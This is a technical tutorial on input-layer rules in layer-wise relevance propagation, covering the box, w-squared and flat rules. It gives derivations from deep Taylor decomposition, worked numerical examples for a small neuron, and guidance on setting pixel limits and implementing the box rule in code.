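# Input-layer rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: box, w-squared and flat

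## What relevance propagation does, and why the first layer gets its own rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for one class, say "rooster", and distributes that score backward, layer by layer, until every pixel of the photograph has a share. A pixel's share is called its relevance, and a picture of all the shares is called a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Researchers use the heatmaps to inspect models, and sometimes find one that makes correct predictions for the wrong reason. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) describes a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright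 tag in the picture.

Most of the backward pass runs between hidden layers, where a couple of standard rules work well. The last step, from the first hidden layer to the pixels, needs its own rule because a zero means something different in a pixel than in a hidden neuron.

### The backward pass

The networks in question are ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A first-layer neuron $j$ reads the input features $x_i$ directly:

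$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Neurons further up do the same with the activations $a_j$ in place of the $x_i$.

To explain a prediction, LRP sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to its score and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. Every neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons or features that feed it. Write $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the amount that input $i$ receives from first-layer neuron $j$. The relevance of the input is the sum of what it receives, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$, and the amounts that neuron $j$ hands out must add up to what it had:

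$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j$$

If each neuron conserves relevance, the pixel relevances add up to the output score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to current in an electrical circuit, where a law that holds at every node also holds for the whole circuit.

Conservation puts few limits on a heatmap, so the result depends mostly on the rule for sharing out the score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that a heatmap giving every pixel an equal part of the score is conservative, and so is one that puts the entire score on the first pixel.

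The basic rule, LRP-0 (also known as the z-rule), shares relevance in proportion to input times weight:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of terms $x_i w_i$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argue in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) that if $x_i$ measures how strongly a feature is present, the feature should count as relevant when it is present and the classifier reacts to it. The product reflects both conditions, while the gradient reflects only the classifier's reaction. In their example, the gradient highlights the empty street in a photograph of a scooter, because placing motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

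LRP-0 has a numerical weakness that Bach and colleagues already noted: positive and negative contributions can cancel, which leaves a denominator near zero and enormous shares of either sign. (A common repair, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator.) In deep networks it also tends to give noisy heatmaps. For hidden layers a popular alternative is therefore the z-plus rule, which drops the negative weights. With $j$ now the lower neuron and $k$ the one above it,

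$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} R_k$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. Hidden activations are never negative, so no share can be negative either. The denominator vanishes only when nothing pushes neuron $k$ upward. In that case, provided its bias is zero or negative, the neuron is off and has no relevance to pass down. Both guarantees depend on $a_j \ge 0$.

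### What a zero means at the input

In a hidden layer, a zero activation can be read as the absence of the pattern a neuron detects, so it makes sense to give that neuron no relevance. In the input, however, zero usually stands for average grey. Image pipelines usually subtract an average colour and rescale before the network receives anything, which makes dark pixels negative and bright ones positive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the mean image of ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection, is a uniform grey. Pixels on an elephant's flank can have exactly that value even though they are part of the elephant.

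A small example makes the trouble concrete. Take one first-layer neuron with three inputs, weights $(2, -1, 1)$ and bias 0. The inputs are pixels on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), with values $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$: a light pixel, a dark pixel and a grey one. Their contributions are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, so the neuron's activation is 1.5. Let its relevance also be 1.5. LRP-0 then returns

$$(1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

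The dark pixel receives relevance because its value and weight are both negative, which is reasonable. The grey pixel receives none, whatever its weight. If that weight were 100, the neuron would depend overwhelmingly on the pixel staying grey, since a slightly darker value would switch the neuron off, but the pixel's relevance would still be zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero a reasonable but arbitrary reference. It notes that in a network without biases an all-zero input produces an all-zero output, which makes zero neutral in a sense, and that outputs often stay near zero even with biases. But with any reference taken from the input domain, it adds, a missing feature can't be distinguished from a valid one that happens to have the reference value.

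Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed how arbitrary the choice is in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They took a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 to 1, and built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. The second network has identical weights, and its first-layer biases absorb the shift, so both networks compute the same activations, outputs and gradients for every digit. Their LRP heatmaps still differ, because the rule multiplies by the pixel values, which are different in the two codings.

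The example neuron behaves the same way. Suppose we add 1 to every pixel, so that black becomes zero, and lower the bias to −2 to compensate. The inputs are now $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$ and the activation is still 1.5, but LRP-0 now gives approximately $(1.29, -0.21, 0.43)$. The grey pixel has gained relevance and the dark pixel has gone from supporting the neuron to opposing it, although the image and the function are unchanged. Practitioners make this kind of shift when they subtract the mean colour to help training.

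The z-plus rule does worse at the input because its guarantees no longer hold once values can be negative. On the example neuron it gives $(1.5, 0, 0)$. The dark pixel supplied a third of the activation but receives nothing because the rule discards its negative weight. If the grey pixel is darkened to −0.5, the activation falls to 1.0, the terms $x_i w_{ij}^+$ become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the shares become $(2, 0, -1)$. One pixel then receives twice the available relevance, and another receives negative relevance. If the light pixel is also dimmed to 0.25, the terms become 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These sum to zero, so the rule divides by zero even though the neuron is still active at 0.5.

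A variant of the rule uses the positive part of the whole product, $(x_i w_{ij})^+$, instead of $x_i w_{ij}^+$. Papers sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. They are identical for non-negative inputs but differ at the pixels, where inputs can be negative. The product form avoids negative shares. On the example neuron it gives the same result as LRP-0, and the grey pixel again receives zero relevance.

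These problems also appear in real heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues tested several LRP variants, using the same rule in every layer, on networks that detect a digit in a pair of handwritten digits. Pixels were coded from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Some settings left negative relevance in the black areas of the image, where there is no pen stroke. But the older rules produced sharper heatmaps than the new rules the paper proposed, and tended to put little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

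### Deriving a rule from a root point

LRP-0 does not specify what the input is compared with. Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory proposed by Montavon and colleagues, derives the rule from an explicit comparison.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance to the actual input. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, only the slope term remains, and it splits into one term per input. For a building detector, a good root point would be the input photograph with the building blurred away, so that the difference between the two images contains little besides the building. Finding such a point for an entire deep network takes a lot of computation and may fail, but finding one for a single neuron takes a few lines of algebra, so the method performs a separate expansion at every neuron.

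Start with the relevance of first-layer neuron $j$ and treat it as a function of the input. The theory assumes that this relevance is the neuron's activation times a positive constant $c_j$, which stands for everything that happened in the layers above. If the neuron is off, there is nothing to share. If it is on,

$$R_j = c_j\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

A root point $\tilde{x}$ is an input at which the bracket is zero, that is, $\sum_i \tilde{x}_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$. The function is linear wherever the neuron is active, so the expansion has no error term. Taking the slope from the active side gives

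$$R_j = \sum_i \underbrace{c_j w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)}_{R_{i\leftarrow j}}$$

There are infinitely many root points. With three inputs they fill a plane. To pick one, choose a search direction $v$ and move from the actual input along it until the neuron reaches zero:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t\,v_i$$

Putting this into the condition for a root fixes the step length:

$$t = \frac{\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}$$

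Since $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = t\,v_i$, input $i$ receives $c_j w_{ij} v_i t$. The constant $c_j$ and the numerator of $t$ multiply to $R_j$, which leaves

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

Summing over $j$ gives $R_i$, and each neuron can have its own direction. The fraction does not depend on the bias or $c_j$. It depends on the direction of $v$ but not its length, since doubling $v$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The fractions add up to one, so any direction conserves relevance unless it is parallel to the plane of roots, which makes the denominator zero. The fractions are all non-negative if no product $v_i w_{ij}$ is negative and at least one is positive.

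LRP-0 is the case $v = x$, a search along the straight line toward the all-zero input. For the example neuron, the step length is 1 and the root is the origin, a patch of uniform grey. A pixel that is already grey does not change along this line, so it receives no relevance. Recoding the pixels so that black is zero gave a different answer because it turned the search toward a black patch.

The z-plus rule searches for a root along $v_i = x_i 1_{w_{ij}>0}$, which keeps only the components of $x$ with positive weights. For non-negative inputs, this reduces the features that excite the neuron, and the search always finds a root before they reach zero (again with a bias of zero or below). In the example, the light pixel reaches zero first, and the dark pixel alone still holds the neuron at 0.5. The formula continues past that point to a root at $(-0.25, -0.5, 0)$, where the light pixel has turned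 dark. In the other case, the formula divides by zero because the search runs parallel to the plane of roots.

How much authority does the derivation lend to a rule? Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, are sceptical. They observe that knowing the input domain, such as "non-negative" or "any real number", does not single out one root point, and they conclude that no principled way to choose exists. They also show that the origin often fails as a root in the required sense: with a bias of −1 the neuron is already off there, its slope is zero, and an expansion at that point explains nothing. (The search formula escapes this particular trap, because it stops where the neuron reaches zero.)

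Their more serious objection is that $c_j$ depends on the input through all the higher layers, so it can at best be constant within a region where the whole network is linear. The method does not keep the root inside that region, and in a small test network many samples had roots outside it. Defenders of the theory reply that two nested sums dilute the dependence, which is plausible, but they give no bound. The algebra is exact for one neuron with $c_j$ held fixed, but it does not establish that a given $v$ is the right comparison for a given kind of data. That requires knowledge of the inputs and tests on actual heatmaps.

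Three input rules are in common use: the box rule for pixels with known limits, the w-squared rule for real-valued inputs without limits, and the flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly. Their formulas differ only in $v$. The flat rule did not come from deep Taylor decomposition, and Samek and colleagues list it as outside the theory, but a suitable direction reproduces it as long as none of the neuron's weights is zero. On the example neuron, all three rules give the grey pixel a positive share.

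## The box rule for pixels with known limits

A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so on the scale that the network receives, pixel $i$ has a lowest possible value $l_i$ and a highest possible value $h_i$. These limits form a box that contains every possible image, and the box rule (z-B) uses them to choose a root point. Montavon and colleagues introduced the rule in their paper on deep Taylor decomposition. More recently, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to the first layer of a classifier for small colour photographs in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*.

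### A line to the worst corner

Ideally the root point would be the closest one to the actual image that still lies in the box. The closest root overall can fall outside, and Montavon and colleagues note that finding the closest one inside is hard in general. They settle for a root on a single line segment, which runs from the actual image to the corner of the box where neuron $j$'s weighted sum is lowest. Call this the neuron's worst corner, $u_j$. Every pixel with a positive weight is at its lowest value there, and every pixel with a negative weight is at its highest:

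$$u_{ij} = \begin{cases} l_i & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0\\ h_i & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0\end{cases}$$

The search direction is then $v_i = x_i - u_{ij}$. Write $w^-$ for the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Putting $v$ into the general formula for a search direction gives pixel $i$ the term

$$d_{ij} = w_{ij}\,x_i - w_{ij}^+\,l_i - w_{ij}^-\,h_i$$

and the box rule shares relevance in proportion to these terms:

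$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} d_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Papers usually print the numerator this way, but it is easier to understand after splitting $w_{ij}\,x_i$ into its positive-weight and negative-weight parts. It then becomes

$$(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

Only one of these two products can be non-zero, and it equals the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from one of its limits. That limit is the lowest value if the weight is positive and the highest value if negative, so it is the value that would make the pixel's contribution to the neuron's input smallest.

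Different neurons have different worst corners, so the same pixel value can be the worst for one neuron and the best for another. For example, a black pixel in the background of a handwritten digit receives no relevance from a neuron with a positive weight on it, but if the weight is negative, the pixel's term is the largest possible, $(h_i - l_i)|w_{ij}|$. Under LRP-0, with black at zero, the pixel would receive no relevance from either neuron.

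The denominator is the amount by which the neuron's weighted sum falls from the actual image to the worst corner. Each pixel accounts for part of that fall, and the rule scales the parts so that they add up to $R_j$.

### The example neuron again

The neuron from before has weights $(2, -1, 1)$, bias 0 and inputs $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ on a scale from −1 to 1. Its activation and its relevance are both 1.5. With $l = -1$ and $h = 1$, its worst corner is $(-1, 1, -1)$: black, white, black. The terms are

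$$1.5 \times 2 = 3, \qquad (-1.5)\times(-1) = 1.5, \qquad 1 \times 1 = 1$$

They sum to 5.5, which is the fall from 1.5 at the input to −4 at the corner. Sharing out the relevance of 1.5 in these proportions gives

$$(0.818,\ 0.409,\ 0.273)$$

The grey pixel has a value of zero but now receives 18% of the relevance, because a darker pixel in its place would have lowered the activation. LRP-ε can never assign relevance to an input of zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls this an obvious sign of bias and treats it as the main reason to have special input rules.

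That bias can make a heatmap look good, though. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with black at 0 and white at 1, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. Without noise, LRP-0 produced very crisp heatmaps, partly because it multiplies by the input, which blanks out the black background. The heatmaps deteriorated as the noise grew. The box rule does not mask the background this way, so a fuzzier heatmap is not necessarily less accurate.

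The root point for the example is about 27% of the way to the worst corner, since $1.5/5.5 \approx 0.27$:

$$\tilde{x} = (0.091,\ -0.091,\ -0.273)$$

All three pixels have moved, and the weighted sum is zero. The closest root is $(0, -0.25, -0.25)$, which is 0.61 from the input, while this one is 0.64 away. The closest root also lies in the box, as does the uniform grey patch that LRP-0 uses. The example supports Sixt and Landgraf's complaint that an input domain does not determine a root point, since all three roots are valid images but give different relevance scores. The argument for the worst corner is that, for every image in the box, moving towards it changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the neuron's sum, and no pixel leaves its range before the root, provided the neuron is off at the corner.

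### Positivity, conservation and their conditions

No share is negative if the image lies in the box. In that case, $x_i - l_i$ and $w_{ij}^+$ are both at least zero, and $x_i - h_i$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are both at most zero, so both products in the numerator are at least zero. This does not depend on the signs of the limits or the bias. A term can be negative only if its pixel falls outside its stated limits.

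Conservation is almost as quick. The fractions for one neuron have a common denominator, which is the sum of their numerators, so they add up to one whenever that sum is positive. The sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that every pixel with a non-zero weight is at its worst value. The rule then divides zero by zero. This does no harm if the neuron has no relevance to share, so the proof has to show that the neuron is off at its worst corner. Its weighted sum there is

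$$\sum_i \left(l_i w_{ij}^+ + h_i w_{ij}^-\right) + b_j$$

If $l_i \le 0$, $h_i \ge 0$ and $b_j \le 0$, no term in this expression is positive, so the neuron is off at the corner and its relevance there is zero. The weighted sum is positive at the actual image and at most zero at the corner, so it must reach zero somewhere between them, which puts the root inside the box.

The box rule can fail when the lower limit is above zero. If the example neuron has a box from 0.5 to 1, the neuron's activation is lowest at the corner $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, where it is still 0.5. For an image at that corner, all three terms are zero, so the formula cannot distribute the neuron's nonzero relevance. An upper limit below zero causes the same failure in a neuron with the opposite weights.

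A positive bias can have a similar effect. If the box again runs from −1 to 1 but the neuron's bias is raised to 5, the activation is 6.5 at the original input and has a minimum of 1 within the box. The terms are still $(3, 1.5, 1)$, so the shares stay non-negative and add up to 6.5, but the root moves to $(-1.27, 1.27, -1.18)$, where two pixels are darker than black and one is brighter than white. The formula therefore attributes to the pixels some activation that no possible image could remove.

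The three conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. The proof only requires a weighted sum of zero or less at the worst corner, which the example neuron satisfies with any bias up to 4. Montavon and colleagues still met the conditions in full in their digit experiments by keeping all biases at or below zero throughout training. In a later tutorial, they recommend the same for any network that someone intends to explain, and add that negative biases make activations sparser, which helps keep the relevance of different neurons separate.

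Most people explain networks that somebody else has trained, and those have positive biases. There are several ways to deal with them:

- For two large photograph classifiers, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, which adds $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator. With a bias of 5, the example's denominator grows from 5.5 to 10.5 and the pixels receive only 52% of the relevance.
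- The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the denominator as the layer's output for the image minus two outputs for the limits, one using the positive parameters and one using the negative. If the biases are among those parameters, they cancel, and the pixels keep everything.
- Xiong and colleagues add up whatever the biases absorb, along with the effects of numerical stabilisers, and record the total as relevance that the method failed to conserve.

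Neither of the first two treatments is obviously right. With a bias of 3, the example neuron is on for a uniform grey patch, so it seems fair to credit the bias with part of the activation. But the pixels alone can switch the neuron off, and the root lies inside the box, so by the logic of the box rule the pixels should get all of the activation. The extra-neuron treatment gives them 65%.

Choosing a root inside the box does not resolve Sixt and Landgraf's objection about the factor $c_j$, because an image within the pixel limits can still lie outside the region where the whole network is linear. They tested LRP-0, the w-squared rule, the z-plus rule and a related hidden-layer rule, but not the box rule.

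### How much of the share depends on the pixel

Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of pixel $i$'s range and $r_i$ half its width, so that $l_i = m_i - r_i$ and $h_i = m_i + r_i$. For either sign of the weight, the numerator of the box rule can then be written as

$$r_i\,|w_{ij}| + (x_i - m_i)\,w_{ij}$$

The second part is the LRP-0 term with zero placed at the middle of the range. The first part does not depend on the image. Montavon and colleagues point out that the box rule contains such data-independent terms and compare them with the constant in LRP-ε. In the box rule, though, these terms keep the shares from going negative.

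The fixed parts, which depend only on the weights and limits, make up at least half of the denominator for any neuron and any image, because $(x_i - m_i)\,w_{ij}$ is at most $r_i|w_{ij}|$. For the example neuron, the fixed parts are $(2, 1, 1)$ and the parts that depend on the pixels are $(1, 0.5, 0)$, so the fixed parts supply 4 of the 5.5 in the denominator, or 73%.

In a larger example, a neuron reads a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours through 147 weights, each either 1 or −1, and every input is halfway between the middle of its range and one end. Three quarters of the inputs push the neuron up and one quarter push it down. The fixed parts then supply 80% of the denominator. An input that pushes the neuron up receives three times the share of one that pushes it down, so the picture is still visible in the heatmap, but with low contrast. LRP-0, with zero at mid-range, would give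 the two kinds of input shares of equal size and opposite sign.

When a pixel is at the exact middle of its range, its term is $r_i|w_{ij}|$, where $r_i$ is half the width of the range. This term does not contain the pixel value, so mid-range pixels with equal ranges share relevance in proportion to their absolute weights.

The other is a box that widens without end. Set the limits at $-L$ and $L$, and the term becomes $L|w_{ij}| + x_i w_{ij}$. As $L$ grows, the first part swamps the second, and the share of each pixel tends to

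$$\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'j}|}$$

The example neuron gets most of the way there quickly:

| Limits | Light pixel | Dark pixel | Grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.818 | 0.409 | 0.273 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.759 | 0.380 | 0.361 |
| No limits | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the last row, the dark pixel and the grey pixel get the same relevance because their weights have the same size. The search now moves every pixel by the same amount, down for a positive weight and up for a negative one, until the neuron switches off. Importance measures based on absolute weights are much older than LRP, and Montavon and colleagues trace them back to 1991. A heatmap made this way would still vary from image to image, but only because the relevances $R_j$ from the layer above vary. The pattern within a single neuron's patch would always be the same.

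Limits wider than the true pixel range guarantee that no pixel falls outside the box, but they make the relevance depend less on the pixel values. Widening only one limit is worse. With limits of −1 and 99, the example's terms are 3, 99.5 and 1, and the dark pixel receives 96% of the relevance only because it has the negative weight.

### Shifting the pixel scale

Adding a constant to all pixels and adjusting the biases to match changes the heatmaps of LRP-0 but not those of the box rule, as long as the limits shift by the same constant. The box rule uses pixel values only in the differences $x_i - l_i$ and $x_i - h_i$, where the constant cancels. The activations and the relevances $R_j$ are unchanged too, so the heatmap is the same. Rescaling the pixels and their limits also makes no difference, because the matching weights are scaled by the inverse factor and the products stay the same.

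For the example neuron, adding 1 to every input and both limits gives inputs $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$, limits 0 and 2, and a bias of −2. The terms are still 3, 1.5 and 1. Under LRP-0, the same shift turned the dark pixel's relevance negative.

This property does not follow from conservation. Xiong and colleagues show this by writing the same calculation in two equivalent ways. A rule that conserves relevance at every step gives the two inputs shares of 0.75 and 0.25 in one version and 0.625 and 0.375 in the other.

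Kindermans and colleagues, whose digit experiment exposed the problem in LRP-0, did not test the box rule. The closest method they tested was a version of integrated gradients, which averages the network's gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one. They used a black reference image, filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, and recomputed it after the shift. The heatmaps stayed the same because the reference moved with the data, as the box rule's limits do.

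They then found shifts for which the black reference fails. They added the same picture to every digit, rather than one constant, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. A checkered pattern added this way appeared in the heatmaps, and so did a hand-drawn cat faint enough to leave the digit visible.

Whether this shift would affect the box rule's relevances depends on how the user sets the limits. If each pixel has its own $l_i$ and $h_i$, and these move by the amount added at that pixel, the differences cancel as before and no cat can appear. If the whole image shares one pair of limits, they do not cancel. Suppose the shift raises only the third pixel of the example, by 0.3. Limits of −1 and 1.3 for all three pixels would contain every image, but the relevances become $(0.738, 0.443, 0.320)$ instead of $(0.818, 0.409, 0.273)$. Something similar happens in ordinary preprocessing when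 a pipeline subtracts an average image, which differs from pixel to pixel, rather than a single average colour.

Treating positive biases as extra neurons also breaks the invariance, because a shift changes the biases. Adding 1 to every pixel lowers the example neuron's bias from 3 to 1 and raises the pixels' share of the relevance from 65% to 85%. Other neurons have different weights and change by different amounts, so the heatmap as a whole changes. Keeping biases out of the denominator preserves the invariance.

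Invariance to shifts is a modest requirement, since any rule meets it if its reference moves with the data. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) argue for a stricter one, that the search direction should follow how the data actually vary as the feature a neuron detects becomes stronger or weaker, rather than the limits of the input domain. The box rule ignores this variation. In its worst corner, every pixel is at an extreme set by the sign of the neuron's weight, and few photographs contain a patch like that. A root 27% of the way to that corner is a milder image, but it lies in the same direction, and the direction determines each pixel's share of the relevance.

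## Setting the pixel limits and running the box rule

The box rule needs the lowest and highest values that the first layer can receive. These are often not the 0 and 255 of an image file, because preprocessing rescales the pixels first. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), for example, gives the limits as 0 and 255 for unscaled images but −1 and 1 for images that have gone through a scaling step. To find the limits for a given network:

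1. Find the range that the data format allows, whether or not a particular image fills it.
2. Pass both ends of that range through every preprocessing step that changes pixel values.
3. Store one lower and one upper limit per colour channel, in the order in which the network reads the channels.

Most PyTorch classifiers trained on ImageNet receive pixels that the loading code has already divided by 255, so the range is 0 to 1. Normalisation then subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, which gives

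$$l = \frac{0 - 0.485}{0.229} \approx -2.12, \qquad h = \frac{1 - 0.485}{0.229} \approx 2.25$$

Some older classifiers keep the 0–255 scale and only subtract the mean colour, typically 123.68 for red, 116.78 for green and 103.94 for blue.

| Preprocessing | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet normalisation | −2.12 to 2.25 | −2.04 to 2.43 | −1.80 to 2.64 |
| 0–255, mean subtracted | −123.68 to 131.32 | −116.78 to 138.22 | −103.94 to 151.06 |

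Computing these numbers in code is safer than typing them in. The tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* for Zennit, a Python library that implements LRP, passes a tensor of zeros and a tensor of ones through the same normalisation function as the photograph, so the limits update if somebody later changes the normalisation.

The pixel limits also need to have the same channel order as the image. The image library OpenCV loads colours as blue, green, red, while most PyTorch models expect red first. In *Tutorial*, a guide to implementing LRP, Montavon (2016) reverses the channels before normalising. If the limits are in the opposite order to the image, the blue channel gets an upper limit of 2.25, although its values go up to 2.64.

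A single pair of limits for all three channels is simpler but less exact. A code example in IRIS Laboratory's *PyTorch Implementation* uses −123.68 and 151.061, the lowest red value and the highest blue value in the second row of the table. Every pixel value falls within these limits, but the upper limit is almost 20 units too high for red. A mid-grey pixel's red value is then 15% further from its upper limit than it should be, which gives it extra relevance wherever its weight is negative. Blue values similarly get extra relevance wherever their weights are positive.

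### Fixed limits, image limits and data without a ceiling

Using the smallest and largest values in the image as the limits requires no knowledge of the preprocessing and ensures that every pixel lies in the box, but it makes relevance depend on pixels that are not inputs to the neuron. If someone adds a small white label to the corner of a dark photograph, the upper limit rises for the whole image, and the relevance of pixels on the far side changes although their neurons receive the same input.

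Taking the limits from each image's own minimum and maximum works worse for low-contrast images. Suppose a hazy photograph has values only between 0.3 and 0.6, and a neuron with weights $(2, -1, 1)$ and no bias reads the patch $(0.3, 0.6, 0.3)$. Its activation is 0.3, but each pixel is at the limit that minimizes the activation, so every term is zero and the rule divides zero by zero. With fixed limits of −1 and 1, the terms are 2.6, 0.4 and 1.3, and the rule works normally. Published experiments tend to use fixed limits, as Montavon and colleagues did when they used the same black and white values for every digit.

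Scans and spectrograms often lack an obvious ceiling, but preprocessing sometimes creates one. If a pipeline for CT scans clips density values to a window before rescaling them, the ends of that window are the raw limits. If it then standardises each scan by the scan's own mean and standard deviation, the limits have to go through the same calculation, so they will differ from scan to scan. This variation is legitimate because the network's input scale changes too. A spectrogram on a logarithmic scale usually has a floor, set by the small constant that the code adds before taking the logarithm. Its ceiling depends on the loudest sound the recording format can hold, which may be far above anything in the data.

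For inputs that roughly follow a normal distribution, Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* sets the limits at three standard deviations on either side of zero. About 0.27% of normally distributed values fall outside these limits, or about 400 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Most of them do little harm. For example, an input of 3.5 with a weight of −1 gets a term of −0.5, which is small compared with the 3 that an input of zero gets with the same weight. Widening the limits to include every value would remove these negative terms, but a single outlier could then set the limits for the entire dataset, and relevance would depend less on the inputs and more on the weights. Clipping the data to the limits also works, as long as it doesn't change the network's prediction.

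*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) applies the box rule to photographs even though it describes their normalised inputs as only approximately confined to a range. When no range can be justified, a rule without limits is the better choice. Zennit's reference pages recommend the w-squared rule for unbounded values. Xiong and colleagues, who used the box rule for photographs, used LRP-ε for voltage recordings from electrodes in the brain.

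### Three passes through the first layer

The box rule's denominator is the difference between ordinary layer outputs, so the code can avoid a slow pixel-by-pixel computation. It runs the first layer three times: on the image with the original weights, on an image filled with the lower limits using only the positive weights, and on an image filled with the upper limits using only the negative weights. In the pseudocode below, `forward` applies the layer without its bias, and `back` sends a value from each neuron down to its inputs through the same weights.

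```
W_pos = max(W, 0)
W_neg = min(W, 0)

z = forward(x, W) - forward(low, W_pos) - forward(high, W_neg)
s = R / (z + 1e-9)

R_input = x    * back(s, W)
        - low  * back(s, W_pos)
        - high * back(s, W_neg)

heatmap = sum of R_input over the colour channels
```

Take the neuron with weights $(2, -1, 1)$ again, with no bias, a normalised input of $(-0.5, -1, 1)$ and a relevance of 1. The limits are −1 and 1. The three passes give 1, −3 and −1, so $z = 1 + 3 + 1 = 5$ and $s = 0.2$. The last step returns

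$$(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$$

The second and third passes do not depend on the image, so with fixed limits a program can compute them once and reuse them for every heatmap.

Montavon gives two versions of this calculation. The first uses matrix products in NumPy, for a network that reads handwritten digits coded from −1 to 1. The second is for VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, and uses PyTorch's automatic differentiation for the backward step. It computes $z$, multiplies it by $s$ (treated as a constant), and takes gradients with respect to the image and both limit images. Its final line adds the three products, whereas the NumPy version subtracts the last two. Both are right, because the gradients with respect to the limits already include the minus signs. Combining the first half of one version with the second half of the other gives wrong results. Adding the example neuron's limit terms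 instead of subtracting them changes its relevances to $(-0.6, 0, 0)$.

In Zennit the rule is called `ZBox`, and the user supplies the limits as `low` and `high`. Tensors of shape (1, 3, 1, 1) hold one value per channel, which Zennit applies to every pixel. Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* describes the template on which `ZBox` is built: a list of modified inputs, a matching list of modified parameters, and functions that combine the results. Most users apply `ZBox` through a ready-made combination, `EpsilonGammaBox`, which also sets the rules for the other layers.

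*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* builds the rule into the forward pass instead. It divides each neuron's original output by the box denominator, freezes that ratio, and multiplies it by the denominator to get the new output. The output's value stays the same, but its gradient now carries the shares of the box rule.

The pseudocode leaves out biases, as does Montavon's NumPy version. A program that runs complete layers has to clip the biases along with the weights, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* does, so that the biases cancel in the subtraction. If the program clips only the weights, all three passes contain the full bias, and $z$ is too small by $b_j$. With a bias of 1, the example's denominator drops from 5 to 4 and the relevances become $(0.25, 0.5, 0.5)$, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1. Zennit can also set biases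 to zero through its `zero_params` option, which makes no difference for the box rule beyond rounding.

In many networks, batch normalisation rescales each first-layer output before the ReLU. The scale factor can be negative, which flips the signs of weights such as $(2, -1, 1)$ and moves the lowest output to the opposite corner of the box. The program should therefore merge the rescaling into the weights before it separates positive weights from negative ones. Zennit does this with canonizers.

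A convolution often surrounds the image with a border of zeros so that its output keeps the same size. In all three passes the layer adds these zeros itself, so the input and both limits are zero at a padded position. Its term is therefore zero, and all the relevance goes to real pixels. Since the limit images are constant, an implementation could save computation by multiplying each limit by the sum of the relevant weights, once per neuron. But that sum includes weights that fall on the padding, so some relevance is lost at the image border. With a 3-by-3 filter, five of the nine positions at an image corner are padding. If all the weights have the same size, the pixels are at mid-range and the limits are symmetric around zero, the pixels there would receive only four ninths of the neuron's relevance.

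### When the limits stay at 0 and 1

Probably the easiest mistake is to normalise the image but leave the limits at 0 and 1. For the example neuron the three passes now give 1, 0 and −1, so the denominator is 2 instead of 5:

| Limits | First input (−0.5) | Second input (−1) | Third input (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 (wrong) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
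| 0 and 255 (wrong) | −0.004 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1 |

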